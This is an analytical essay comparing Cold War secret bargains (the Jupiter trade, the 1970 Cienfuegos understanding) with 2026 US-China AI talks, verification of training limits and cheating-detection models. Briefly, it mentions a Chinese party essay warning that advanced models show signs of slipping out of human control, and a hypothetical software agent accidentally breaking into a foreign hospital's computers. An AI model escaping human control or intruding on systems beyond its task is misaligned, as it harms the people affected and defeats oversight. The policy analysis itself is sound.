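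Those limits held best when a president was willing to complain, and complaining worked because each side wanted something from the other. Nixon wanted Soviet restraint and a summit, and Moscow wanted arms agreements and an assurance about Cuba. In 2026 Washington is not bargaining for Russian restraint in Cuba, and Russia has offered the island aid but no protection. If Trump decides against an attack, the more likely reasons are the cost of the war with Iran, the difficulty of governing Cuba afterwards, or a deal with Havana.

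## Why would leaders keep a bargain secret, and when does a secret promise hold?

Leaders usually keep a bargain secret because voters, allies or colleagues would punish them for what they give up in it. But a secret promise is easier to break, because few people would notice. It can still hold if the two governments expect to need each other again, can soon see whether the other is cheating, and would gain little by cheating. The Jupiter trade and the private settlement of 1970 mostly met these conditions. Both governments also gave up little by keeping these bargains, so they are weak evidence about how a more demanding secret promise would fare.

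### Why public commitments are easier to believe

The usual argument for public commitments comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model of a crisis, two leaders try to outlast each other, and either can end the contest by attacking or by giving way. Giving way brings audience costs, the political damage at home from publicly retreating from a commitment, and the longer the dispute stays in public view, the higher these costs climb. A bluffing leader would not want them to grow, so one who keeps escalating in public is probably serious, and the other side can learn this before anyone fights.

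Theorists call private promises cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them and a liar would make them just as readily. Robert Kennedy's promise about the Jupiter missiles looks like cheap talk, since he made it to one man, alone, and the president could have disowned it.

But Fearon was writing about threats, and publicity does less to make a concession credible. American voters might well have punished a president who threatened Cuba in public and then did nothing. Few would have punished Kennedy for breaking a promise to leave Castro alone or to remove missiles from Turkey. They were more likely to punish him for making such promises. Announcing the Jupiter trade would have hurt Kennedy at once and given Khrushchev little evidence that American voters would hold him to it. It would also have staked Kennedy's reputation with other governments, but that is a different penalty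 from punishment by voters.

Scholars also dispute how much audience costs matter even for threats. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found little sign of them in past crises. Slantchev's *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* summarizes Trachtenberg's 2012 article as claiming that democratic leaders avoid tying their hands in public, that their opponents ignore it when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. The missile crisis is one of Trachtenberg's cases. Gromyko had warned that putting missiles in Cuba would create serious domestic pressure on the American president, but Khrushchev was apparently not "particularly interested".

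Slantchev, a political scientist, answers that Gromyko at least saw the pressure. He also argues that leaders would hardly take such trouble to avoid public commitments unless they expected to suffer for breaking them. This avoidance makes the theory hard to test. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, explain that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science because leaders who foresaw large costs would never back down, so nobody would observe the costs. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, argue that case histories are much less useful for assessing these costs than Trachtenberg believes.

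Trachtenberg's choice of cases adds to the difficulty. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, which quote his article, he studied great-power crises that ended without war. That leaves out any crisis in which a public commitment pushed a leader into fighting, the danger central to the theory. His evidence shows that leaders often prefer vague or private threats, but it is weaker on what happens when they cannot avoid public ones.

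### Why leaders go private

Fearon's model also assumes that a public threat does not make it harder for the other side to give way. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) drops this assumption and gives both leaders a domestic audience. A public threat then commits the leader who makes it, but it also makes yielding more damaging to the opponent at home. A private threat is less believable but easier to give in to, and Kurizaki shows that it can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one. His historical example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada.

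Two older disputes show the danger Kurizaki has in mind. Fearon himself noted that when Britain moved troops publicly in 1755, it became harder for the French to back down. Slantchev adds the 1962 war between China and India. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, had kept his border negotiations with China secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. After the public outcry, his government refused the concessions China wanted, and China attacked. Slantchev thinks the two countries might have settled the dispute in private. Nobody can know whether they would have, but publication clearly made it harder for Nehru to compromise.

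Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argues that governments leave agreements unwritten or unsigned when they need to move quickly, want to avoid ratification, expect circumstances to change, or have something to hide. A treaty makes a promise more credible because it visibly stakes a country's reputation on keeping it, but it takes time, usually needs a legislature's approval, and is awkward to change.

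Lipson gives different reasons for the informality of the two halves of the 1962 settlement. Kennedy and Khrushchev put the main points of the Cuban half in letters because they had no time for anything else. The Jupiter trade was even less formal because Washington worried about its image as a great power and, to a lesser extent, its standing in NATO. Lipson is probably right about the hurry in October, but Kennedy's reluctance to commit himself better explains why the Cuban half was still unsigned in January.

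Lipson describes several drawbacks of secrecy. A hidden agreement cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Britain and France made secret arrangements before the First World War that did nothing to restrain Germany, and the two countries came to have quite different ideas of their obligations to each other. Hidden agreements also bind later governments weakly and confuse officials who do not know about them. After the Second World War, West European governments secretly helped the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, because the embargo was unpopular with their own voters. Congress, unaware of this help, passed a law to cut off aid to allies who refused to cooperate.

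A leader who makes a secret promise must also be able to keep it without asking anyone who doesn't know about it. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, former members of Kennedy's government stressed that his assurance about the Jupiters was within his powers as president and needed no support from Congress. This was true, but he still needed Turkey's agreement, and its generals took months to persuade.

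### What can hold a secret promise in place

No court enforces promises like these, so Lipson looks for agreements that enforce themselves because each side believes, at every moment, that it gains more by keeping the agreement than by ending it. That calculation depends on the immediate gain from cheating, the future benefits that cheating would destroy, how much the government cares about the future, and how much cheating would damage its reputation. Lipson points out that promises are weakest in an emergency, because a government facing war cares mostly about the present.

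A leader's reputation can matter even when a promise is secret, because the other government will remember whether it was kept. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) lists several ways in which costless private diplomacy can change what adversaries believe. One, from the political scientist Anne Sartori, is that a government needs others to believe it in later bargaining, so it has a reason to be honest. Robert Kennedy used this argument when he reminded Dobrynin that President Kennedy had kept his promise about Thailand. The argument holds only between governments that expect many more dealings, as Washington and Moscow did.

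The other side's power to reveal a secret promise can also make the promise credible. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues that a leader with strong opponents at home takes a risk by secretly reassuring an enemy, because the enemy could publish the reassurance and those opponents could then punish the leader. She calls this "autonomous risk" because the leader can no longer control it. An enemy who understands the risk has reason to think the leader is sincere. Her cases are Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo accord in 1993.

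The Jupiter trade only partly fits the argument. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that publication of Khrushchev's letter could ruin his own political career, which showed Moscow how much damage exposure could do. But he said this while handing the letter back, which deprived Moscow of its best proof. The threat of exposure would also have been a weak way to enforce the promise, because if President Kennedy had kept the Jupiters in Turkey, he could have cited their presence as evidence that he had never agreed to remove them.

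Even true revelations can fail, because officials can deny them. Bundy and Rusk went on denying an explicit promise after Khrushchev's memoirs had described the trade, according to the National Security Archive. False leaks make denial easier. A Tufts University event report on recent talks between Washington, Moscow and Kyiv lists leaks, "true or false", among the dangers of relying too much on secrecy. Exposure is therefore better at showing that a leader means a promise when making it than at punishing the leader for breaking it later.

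A secret promise is most dependable when each side can see the other carry it out. Moscow could watch for the removal of the Jupiters, just as American pilots could count missiles on the decks of Soviet ships. Some scholars think outward cooperation can reassure even without such proof. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) models a hostile government that finds it costly to keep up a cooperative front while secretly making other plans, so the front is some evidence that a government is not hostile. Relying on such evidence is risky, though, because in November 1962 Moscow cooperated visibly over the missiles while giving false assurances about the smaller warheads.

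### A simple model of cheating and detection

A simple example with invented numbers shows how patience and detection work together. Suppose two governments each gain R for every period (say, a month) in which both hold back. A government that secretly cheats gains a larger amount, T, in each period until the other side finds out, which takes k periods. After that, restraint ends for good and each side gets only P per period, which is less than R. Each government gives the next period a weight of d compared with this one, so if d = 0.9, it values a gain next month at nine tenths of the same gain today.

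Keeping faith forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T for the first k periods and P in every period after that, which adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ]/(1 − d). Keeping faith is at least as good when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. For a government with d = 0.9, d⁶ is 0.53 and d⁷ is 0.48, so restraint holds only if the other side finds cheating within six periods. For a less patient government with d = 0.8, the limit is three periods. The table shows some variations.

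| Case | Slowest detection that still works, d = 0.9 | Slowest detection that still works, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| Cheating gains less (T = 3.5) | 15 periods | 7 periods |
| Collapse hurts less (P = 2) | 3 periods | 1 period |
| The cheater also pays a single penalty of 10 on discovery | 8 periods | 4 periods |

The last row adds a penalty that a public promise might bring, such as a scandal at home or a loss of trust abroad. The penalty is worth more than three periods of restraint, but it extends the limit by only one or two periods because it comes late. Reducing the gain from cheating has a much larger effect in this example. A government that wanted a secret understanding to last would do well to choose a subject where cheating gains little or is detected quickly, and to worry less about the wording.

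The model leaves out that both sides must agree on what counts as cheating, which Washington and Moscow did not in 1970. Lipson cites work by George Downs and David Rocke on the danger that one government will punish a violation that never happened and set off a spiral of retaliation. In the model, one discovery of cheating ends the bargain, but in practice it usually doesn't. Kissinger complained about the tender, Moscow moved it, and the understanding survived.

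SALT II, the arms treaty that the Senate never approved, is a closer match than anything in Cuba. Lipson calls the two governments' observance of its limits the only major informal agreement in the history of superpower arms control. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Each side could monitor the other's large weapons fairly well. The arrangement lasted until late 1986, when the United States exceeded the limits, citing Soviet violations.

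### How well the theories fit Cuba

Kurizaki's argument fits 1970 best. Kissinger's offer to call the deployment a training exercise let Moscow give way without seeming to. The Pentagon had already disclosed what was in the harbour, but no ultimatum was made public. Soviet leaders did not have to worry about voters, but they did have to consider resentful admirals and their ally in Havana.

Kurizaki's theory is chiefly about how secrecy protects a leader who gives in to a challenge. In 1962 the leader who most needed secrecy was Kennedy, who was threatening and conceding in the same conversation. Khrushchev had to retreat in public with only the promise about Cuba to show for it. The Jupiter trade therefore supports the general idea that secrecy makes concessions easier, but it does not fit Kurizaki's particular case neatly.

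The 1979 dispute over the Soviet brigade is a rough comparison with Cienfuegos, because this time the Americans began in public. Carter's public stand did not move Moscow, and he is the nearest example in the Cuban record of a president incurring audience costs. Publicity alone does not explain the failure, because Moscow also had the better case and much less reason to think Washington would act.

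The detection model fits the large weapons well. American analysts reported a probable base at Cienfuegos about five weeks after construction began, so the Soviets could not have hoped to use it for long unnoticed. The model does not fit the tactical warheads well, because Moscow removed them even though Washington had not detected them. It probably did so because Khrushchev had come to think that keeping them was more dangerous than removing them.

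The American promise not to invade does not fit the model at all. An invasion would be visible immediately, and a successful one would leave the United States in control of Cuba even after the understanding collapsed. The harm an invasion would have done to the United States protected Cuba more than the prospect of losing future cooperation did.

Lipson's warnings about hidden agreements fit the record closely. Secretary of State Rogers did not know what Kissinger had told Dobrynin, and Carter's officials had to search old files to learn what the understanding covered. To tell whether two governments have a tacit bargain, Lipson also suggests checking whether one accuses the other of betrayal when the other departs from it. Kissinger charged Moscow with "bad faith" over Cienfuegos although he privately doubted that it had broken the understanding, which suggests that such accusations can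 also be a bargaining move.

Lipson warns in a note that a bargain is vulnerable when one side gets its benefits early and the other has to wait, since the first may then stop performing. The Jupiter trade had this weakness, because the Soviet missiles were out of Cuba by November 1962 and Kennedy did not have to remove the Jupiters until the following spring. He kept his promise anyway, partly because he wanted other agreements with Khrushchev and partly because the Jupiters were worth so little.

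Lipson treats the Jupiters as a minor matter, arguing that Washington made a removal it already favoured look like a concession and that Soviet behaviour would probably have been much the same without it. This overstates how settled the removal was before the crisis, but the worry that a kept promise may have changed little is sound. According to the abstract of *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), governments often keep treaties because the treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Kennedy did not want to invade Cuba or to keep the Jupiters. The limits on Soviet naval tenders are the best counterexample, because the Soviet navy did want to use Cuban ports.

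### Learning only from secrets that came out

All this evidence comes from secrets that somebody eventually revealed. Gill and Spirling point out that theories about diplomatic secrecy are easier to propose than to test, and that scholars cannot even say which subjects diplomats tend to discuss in private. Nobody has a list of secret promises, so nobody can work out how often leaders keep them.

It is hard to tell which way this distorts the picture. Officials like to write about secret bargains that worked, as Kennedy's officials did, which makes success look common. A government hurt by a broken promise may reveal it in anger, which would make failure look common, or it may keep quiet out of embarrassment at having trusted an enemy. Refused offers are even less likely to leave a trace.

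The documents also tend to surface when a government falls. Leon Trotsky published the tsar's secret treaties after the Russian Revolution. Historians have the secret protocols dividing Eastern Europe between Hitler and Stalin because the Allies captured Germany's archives, and Moscow called the copies forgeries until 1989. Dobrynin's cables about the Jupiters came out as the Soviet Union was ending or soon afterwards. If both governments survive and still prefer silence, their secret understandings are probably missing from the record.

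The missile crisis is also the most closely studied crisis of the nuclear age, partly because it ended without war. Scholars would draw a different lesson from a secret promise that helped cause a war by misleading one side about what the other would do. The Jupiter trade and the 1970 settlement are not independent tests, because the same two governments made both through the same ambassador, and the Soviets entered the second after seeing Washington keep its word on the first.

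## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI so far?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up the AI incident channel. In 2024 their leaders also said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the American treasury secretary, they agreed in November 2026 that humans must also be involved in major military operations. Neither government has publicly promised to slow or limit the development of AI.

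### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the two sides published separate summaries. The Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American technology restrictions.

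Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House wrote afterwards that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing's summary said the same in almost the same words. They signed nothing and set out no way to verify compliance. Biden gave nothing up, since keeping a human in control had been published American policy since 2022, but he gained a statement of the same position from Beijing.

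Biden left office two months later. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement since, but the lists of results they published after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 don't include it.

### The September texts

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of that meeting and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang saw no major breakthroughs in science and technology.

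By July the two governments were planning talks on AI (Asia Times, 2026), which they held on the weekend before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. Chinese state radio described the talks as a first dialogue on AI within the existing trade consultations, which is why the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), he proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

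The summit seemed at first to have produced little on AI. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished "without a formal AI agreement". Late that night the White House released its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

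| | White House | Chinese State Council, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
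| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House and State Council accounts differ in their verbs and dates, but the differences matter little. The White House wrote as though the dialogue already existed, and the State Council as though the two sides still had to create it. Both called the November exchange the "next" one, so both were probably counting the talks before the summit. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, but a meeting in November fits either wording.

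The two governments used different names for the technology, though they probably meant the same thing. Trump uses "superintelligence" as a new name for the whole field of AI, while most researchers use it only for AI that would far surpass people at nearly everything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used the ordinary Chinese word for AI in its text of the results and listed no agreement about terminology. Xi may have gone along with the term out of courtesy, or the White House may have mistaken politeness for consent. Either way, one government's list is poor evidence of what the other accepted.

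Xinhua listed AI seventh of eight points, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. It also said the two countries' armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. That memorandum could be more useful than the AI incident channel if an AI system is ever involved in a military accident, because military officers would be talking to their counterparts.

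Neither government said what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

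The gap is serious because the channel's usefulness depends on which events the two governments would report. If a company found that its software agent had accidentally broken into a foreign hospital's computers, its government might well want to warn the other side before anyone mistook the intrusion for an attack. It would be very unlikely to report an intrusion that its own spies had ordered. In most real cases, it will be unclear at first whether an intrusion was accidental or ordered. Washington and Moscow never settled what counted as a submarine base either, but they could at least argue about a particular ship in a particular harbour.

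### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the dialogue to move forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two sides would share methods of testing advanced models before release and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but announced no limit on what either country could build.

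Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. The new rules also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and three accounts of their conversation on AI are public. In Xinhua's account, which Guangming Online carried as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua also reported that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It did not report an agreement about AI, and it used Trump's term "super intelligence" only when describing his remarks.

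Trump told NBC that he and Xi were both very interested in AI and thought some minimum guardrails would be good, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed what the minimum was.

Bessent made the strongest claim. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. But he described the agreement inconsistently, saying at one point that it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes and at others that it covered only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a battle already under way would break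 the agreement under his broadest wording but not his narrowest. He also did not say how much a human would have to do, so an officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds might count as involved.

Bessent had an interest in making the trip look productive, and Beijing has apparently not confirmed what he described. His account may still be roughly right, since Xi's reported remark about human control is similar and Chinese summaries often include only what Xi said. Most likely, each leader stated a principle the other found easy to accept. The principle would cover the 2024 statement, since firing a nuclear weapon is a major military operation. Armed forces that already want human commanders to order major operations would give up very little by accepting it.

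It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange, as Bessent's speech suggested it might, or officials may have met without saying so. Neither government has announced that the AI incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

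### What a public promise would cost Trump

Trump has said that the main thing in AI is beating China, and much of his public position is based on that goal. In September, when he agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, the day he met Xi, he told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for coordination. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already sought to limit the September agreement, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

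Purely domestic proposals meet the same resistance. In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed American legislation that included outside testing and a waiting period before a company used a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms shape to suit themselves. People who object to such rules when an American company proposes them are unlikely to welcome them in a bargain with China.

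Voters seem much less hostile. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A president who promised to slow AI down might therefore gain support.

The poll is weaker evidence than it looks because its question was about speed, not a deal. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still be furious at a president who lets China catch up. Opponents would certainly say a deal did that, much as Kennedy expected Republicans to say he had sold out Turkey. Companies and officials who oppose limits also follow the subject every day, unlike most of the 64 percent.

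Trump has raised his own audience costs by opposing regulation very publicly, though he left himself some room by using the word "minimum". A modest public promise, on testing for example, would probably cause little more than an argument with some of his advisers. A promise to hold back the most capable American models would contradict what he has been telling voters about the race.

### What it would cost Xi

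Xi risks almost nothing by talking about AI safety in public, and he does so. His officials routinely use the phrase "human control". In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that runaway growth in their abilities could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language about that danger in such an authoritative publication.

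The essay shows that the party now allows its own theorists to treat the danger as real, and that officials who want to restrain AI can cite the party's journal. It does not commit the government to anything, including an agreement with Washington. Chinese scholars have some latitude too. After the September summit Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, told state radio that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI's direction and its pace, a word Trump's officials avoid.

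Xi's difficulty would be appearing to give in. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times, state media and commentators in China were saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls on Chinese AI, and generally thought these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The chip restrictions of 16 November fitted that story. A Chinese leader who accepted a limit three days later would have had to explain why he was restricting an industry that the United States was already trying to hold back.

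Xi has no election to lose and controls most of what Chinese newspapers print, so he could survive the embarrassment more easily than an American president could. But he could also more easily make a public promise and ignore it. His public words on AI are therefore less informative than Trump's, because Trump suffers politically when he says something unpopular with his own side.

### Is there a secret limit?

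There is no public evidence that Washington and Beijing have secretly agreed to limit AI. No official has described such an agreement, no document has surfaced, and reporters covering the talks have not alleged one. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the talks as covering model testing and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development".

The silence proves little by itself, because a well-kept secret would look much the same from outside. The two governments' actions are better evidence. The Jupiter trade left a visible clue in its firm deadline, and there is nothing comparable now. Three days before the leaders met, Washington made it harder for China to obtain chips. The day after, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he accused China of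 using in cyberattacks.

None of this rules out a narrower private promise, such as not letting AI systems attack each other's nuclear command networks. The leaders could make one without changing anything that outsiders can see. It would restrain only that use of AI, so companies in both countries could keep training stronger models.

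## Could a confidential understanding between leaders restrain AI?

A confidential understanding could probably hold the United States and China to a few narrow limits, such as keeping AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks. It would be a poor way to slow frontier AI, because neither government can reliably see what the other's companies are training, the advantage from a hidden breach could grow each month, and a US president could hardly hold back American companies without many people learning why.

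### What secrecy could offer

A public promise to hold back the strongest models would do Trump serious political damage at home, and Xi would look weak if he made one while American chip controls were in place. Each could privately make a concession that he could not defend at home, as Kennedy did over the Jupiter missiles.

Private talks are also quick. Kissinger first complained to Dobrynin about Cienfuegos on 25 September 1970, and 18 days later the Soviet news agency publicly denied any intention to build a base. The talks that produced the first US–Soviet limits on strategic arms lasted thirty months, from November 1969 to May 1972, and AI models now change far more in thirty months than missiles did then.

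The terms of a confidential understanding are also easy to adjust. Kissinger moved from objecting to a base to objecting to a ship without reopening a treaty or seeking a Senate vote. Nobody can list today which abilities of AI models will be dangerous in two years, so a bargain that leaders can amend quickly is attractive. But easy adjustment also let Kissinger demand more than Moscow thought it had conceded.

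A private bargain may also be a step towards a public one. The Soviet denial of 1970 grew out of a private exchange, and Nixon told television interviewers in January 1971 that servicing nuclear submarines from Cuba would break the understanding. After Kennedy's officials denied the Jupiter trade, however, the truth became more embarrassing each year. Leaders who hope to publish a bargain later would do better to say nothing about it than to lie.

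### What each side could see

American planes could photograph missile sites in Cuba, and satellites can photograph a large data centre. But the data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Inspectors may not be able to ignore data centres that seem too small for a large training run, because better algorithms get more out of each chip and distributed training lets a developer combine several small sites. Even centres with a few hundred chips might need monitoring. One promising method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need faster links than running a finished model does. Engineers could probably do this with existing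 technology, but the method has many drawbacks. More effective methods depend on strong security and would take at least two years to develop.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Governments would need to confirm that known data centres were doing only the work their owners declared, and that nobody was hiding other data centres. Some checks would use functions built into the chips, and others would use outside devices. Physically secured chips could rerun declared work to see whether it gave the same result. Power meters could be used to check whether that work accounted for all the computing at the site.

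These checks would be hard to keep secret, because people would ask why a government had put sealed chips and power meters in a rival's data centres. Washington and Beijing could try a cover story, as Kennedy did when he presented the removal of the Jupiters as modernisation. They already plan to exchange methods of testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), and might describe the devices as part of that exchange. The story would have to convince hundreds of technicians in both countries.

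Checks built into American chips might also miss much of China's computing. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. Both countries would have to build compatible checks into their own chips and trust those in the other's.

Better algorithms are even harder to monitor, since a researcher can memorise one and leave with it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was allowed into Anthropic in October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information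 that could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A foreign intelligence service would have less access and the same difficulty interpreting what it found.

Governments have other ways to learn about a breach. An employee may talk, a spy may steal a document, or a company may release a model much stronger than it should have been able to build. These can work, but they take time, and nobody can count on them.

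### How quickly would cheating pay?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software. If one country paused and the other secretly kept to this trend, the gap between them would grow quickly.

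| How long the breach stays hidden | Growth in the cheater's time horizon |
|---|---|
| Five weeks, about what American analysts needed at Cienfuegos | 1.25 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times |
| One year | 10 times |
| Two years, the least that the stronger checks would take to develop | 100 times |

In the simple model of cheating and detection, restraint holds if the other side would discover cheating within six months. This assumes monthly payoffs of R = 3 for mutual restraint, T = 5 for hidden cheating and P = 1 after collapse, with a monthly discount factor of d = 0.9.

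That assumes a month of cheating is always worth the same. Suppose instead that the extra gain from cheating, T − R, starts at 2 and doubles every 3.6 months. It then grows by a factor of g = 2^(1/3.6), or about 1.21, each month. Cheating for k months before discovery pays unless

2 × [1 + dg + (dg)² + … + (dg)ᵏ⁻¹] ≤ (R − P) × dᵏ/(1 − d).

The left side is the extra gain while the breach stays hidden, and the right side is the value of the cooperation that the cheater then loses. Restraint holds if the breach stays hidden for four months, when the gain is 9.2 and the loss 13.1, but fails at five months, when the gain is 12.0 and the loss 11.8. The longest a breach can stay hidden without restraint failing has therefore fallen from six months to four, or from three months to two for a less patient government with d = 0.8.

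Even this limit may be too generous. Khrushchev could ship his missiles home, but a company that found a better training method would still know it after the bargain collapsed, so a cheater would keep some of its lead. If that raises P from 1 to 2, the limit for the patient government is three months.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the value of cheating doubles whenever the time horizon does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This matters less at today's horizons, because above 30 minutes the relation between human time and difficulty was close to regular. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for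 uncertainty in how long people take and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time, which the calculation uses, moved by less than 10 percent.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious doubt. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's figure. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If work inside the companies is the better guide, a hidden breach gains value more slowly and the limit moves back towards six months. That limit would still be too short for governments whose best tools for detecting a breach are years away.

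### Who would have to know

Nine people, including the president, knew of the Jupiter trade, and the official who ran the removal did not know the reason for it. This was possible because the government controlled the warheads and needed only Turkey and Italy to agree. But private companies build frontier AI, so a president who wanted to stop a training run would have to persuade or compel their executives, who would answer to investors, and thousands of engineers would notice. Amodei's proposed waiting period would need legislation, which suggests that a president could not simply order a pause.

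A president might get around this by asking a few chief executives to slow down and giving a different public reason, such as safety testing. Some might agree if they believed their Chinese competitors were stopping too. But removing the Jupiter missiles cost no company revenue, while a pause would cost AI firms revenue and give each of them a motive to challenge the reason it was given. Beijing could probably instruct its companies with less explanation, so Washington would be more suspicious of any breach by a Chinese firm. The problem mostly disappears if the promise covers only military and intelligence uses of AI.

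The wording of a promise would also cause trouble, as the word "base" did in 1970. A promise not to build "super intelligence" could forbid almost everything under the White House's meaning of the term and, for now, nothing under the researchers' meaning. A cap on the computing used in training would be more exact, but better algorithms would let companies build stronger models under the same cap each year. A list of prohibited acts would last better, because a rule such as "Do not enter this kind of network" means roughly the same thing whatever the model can do.

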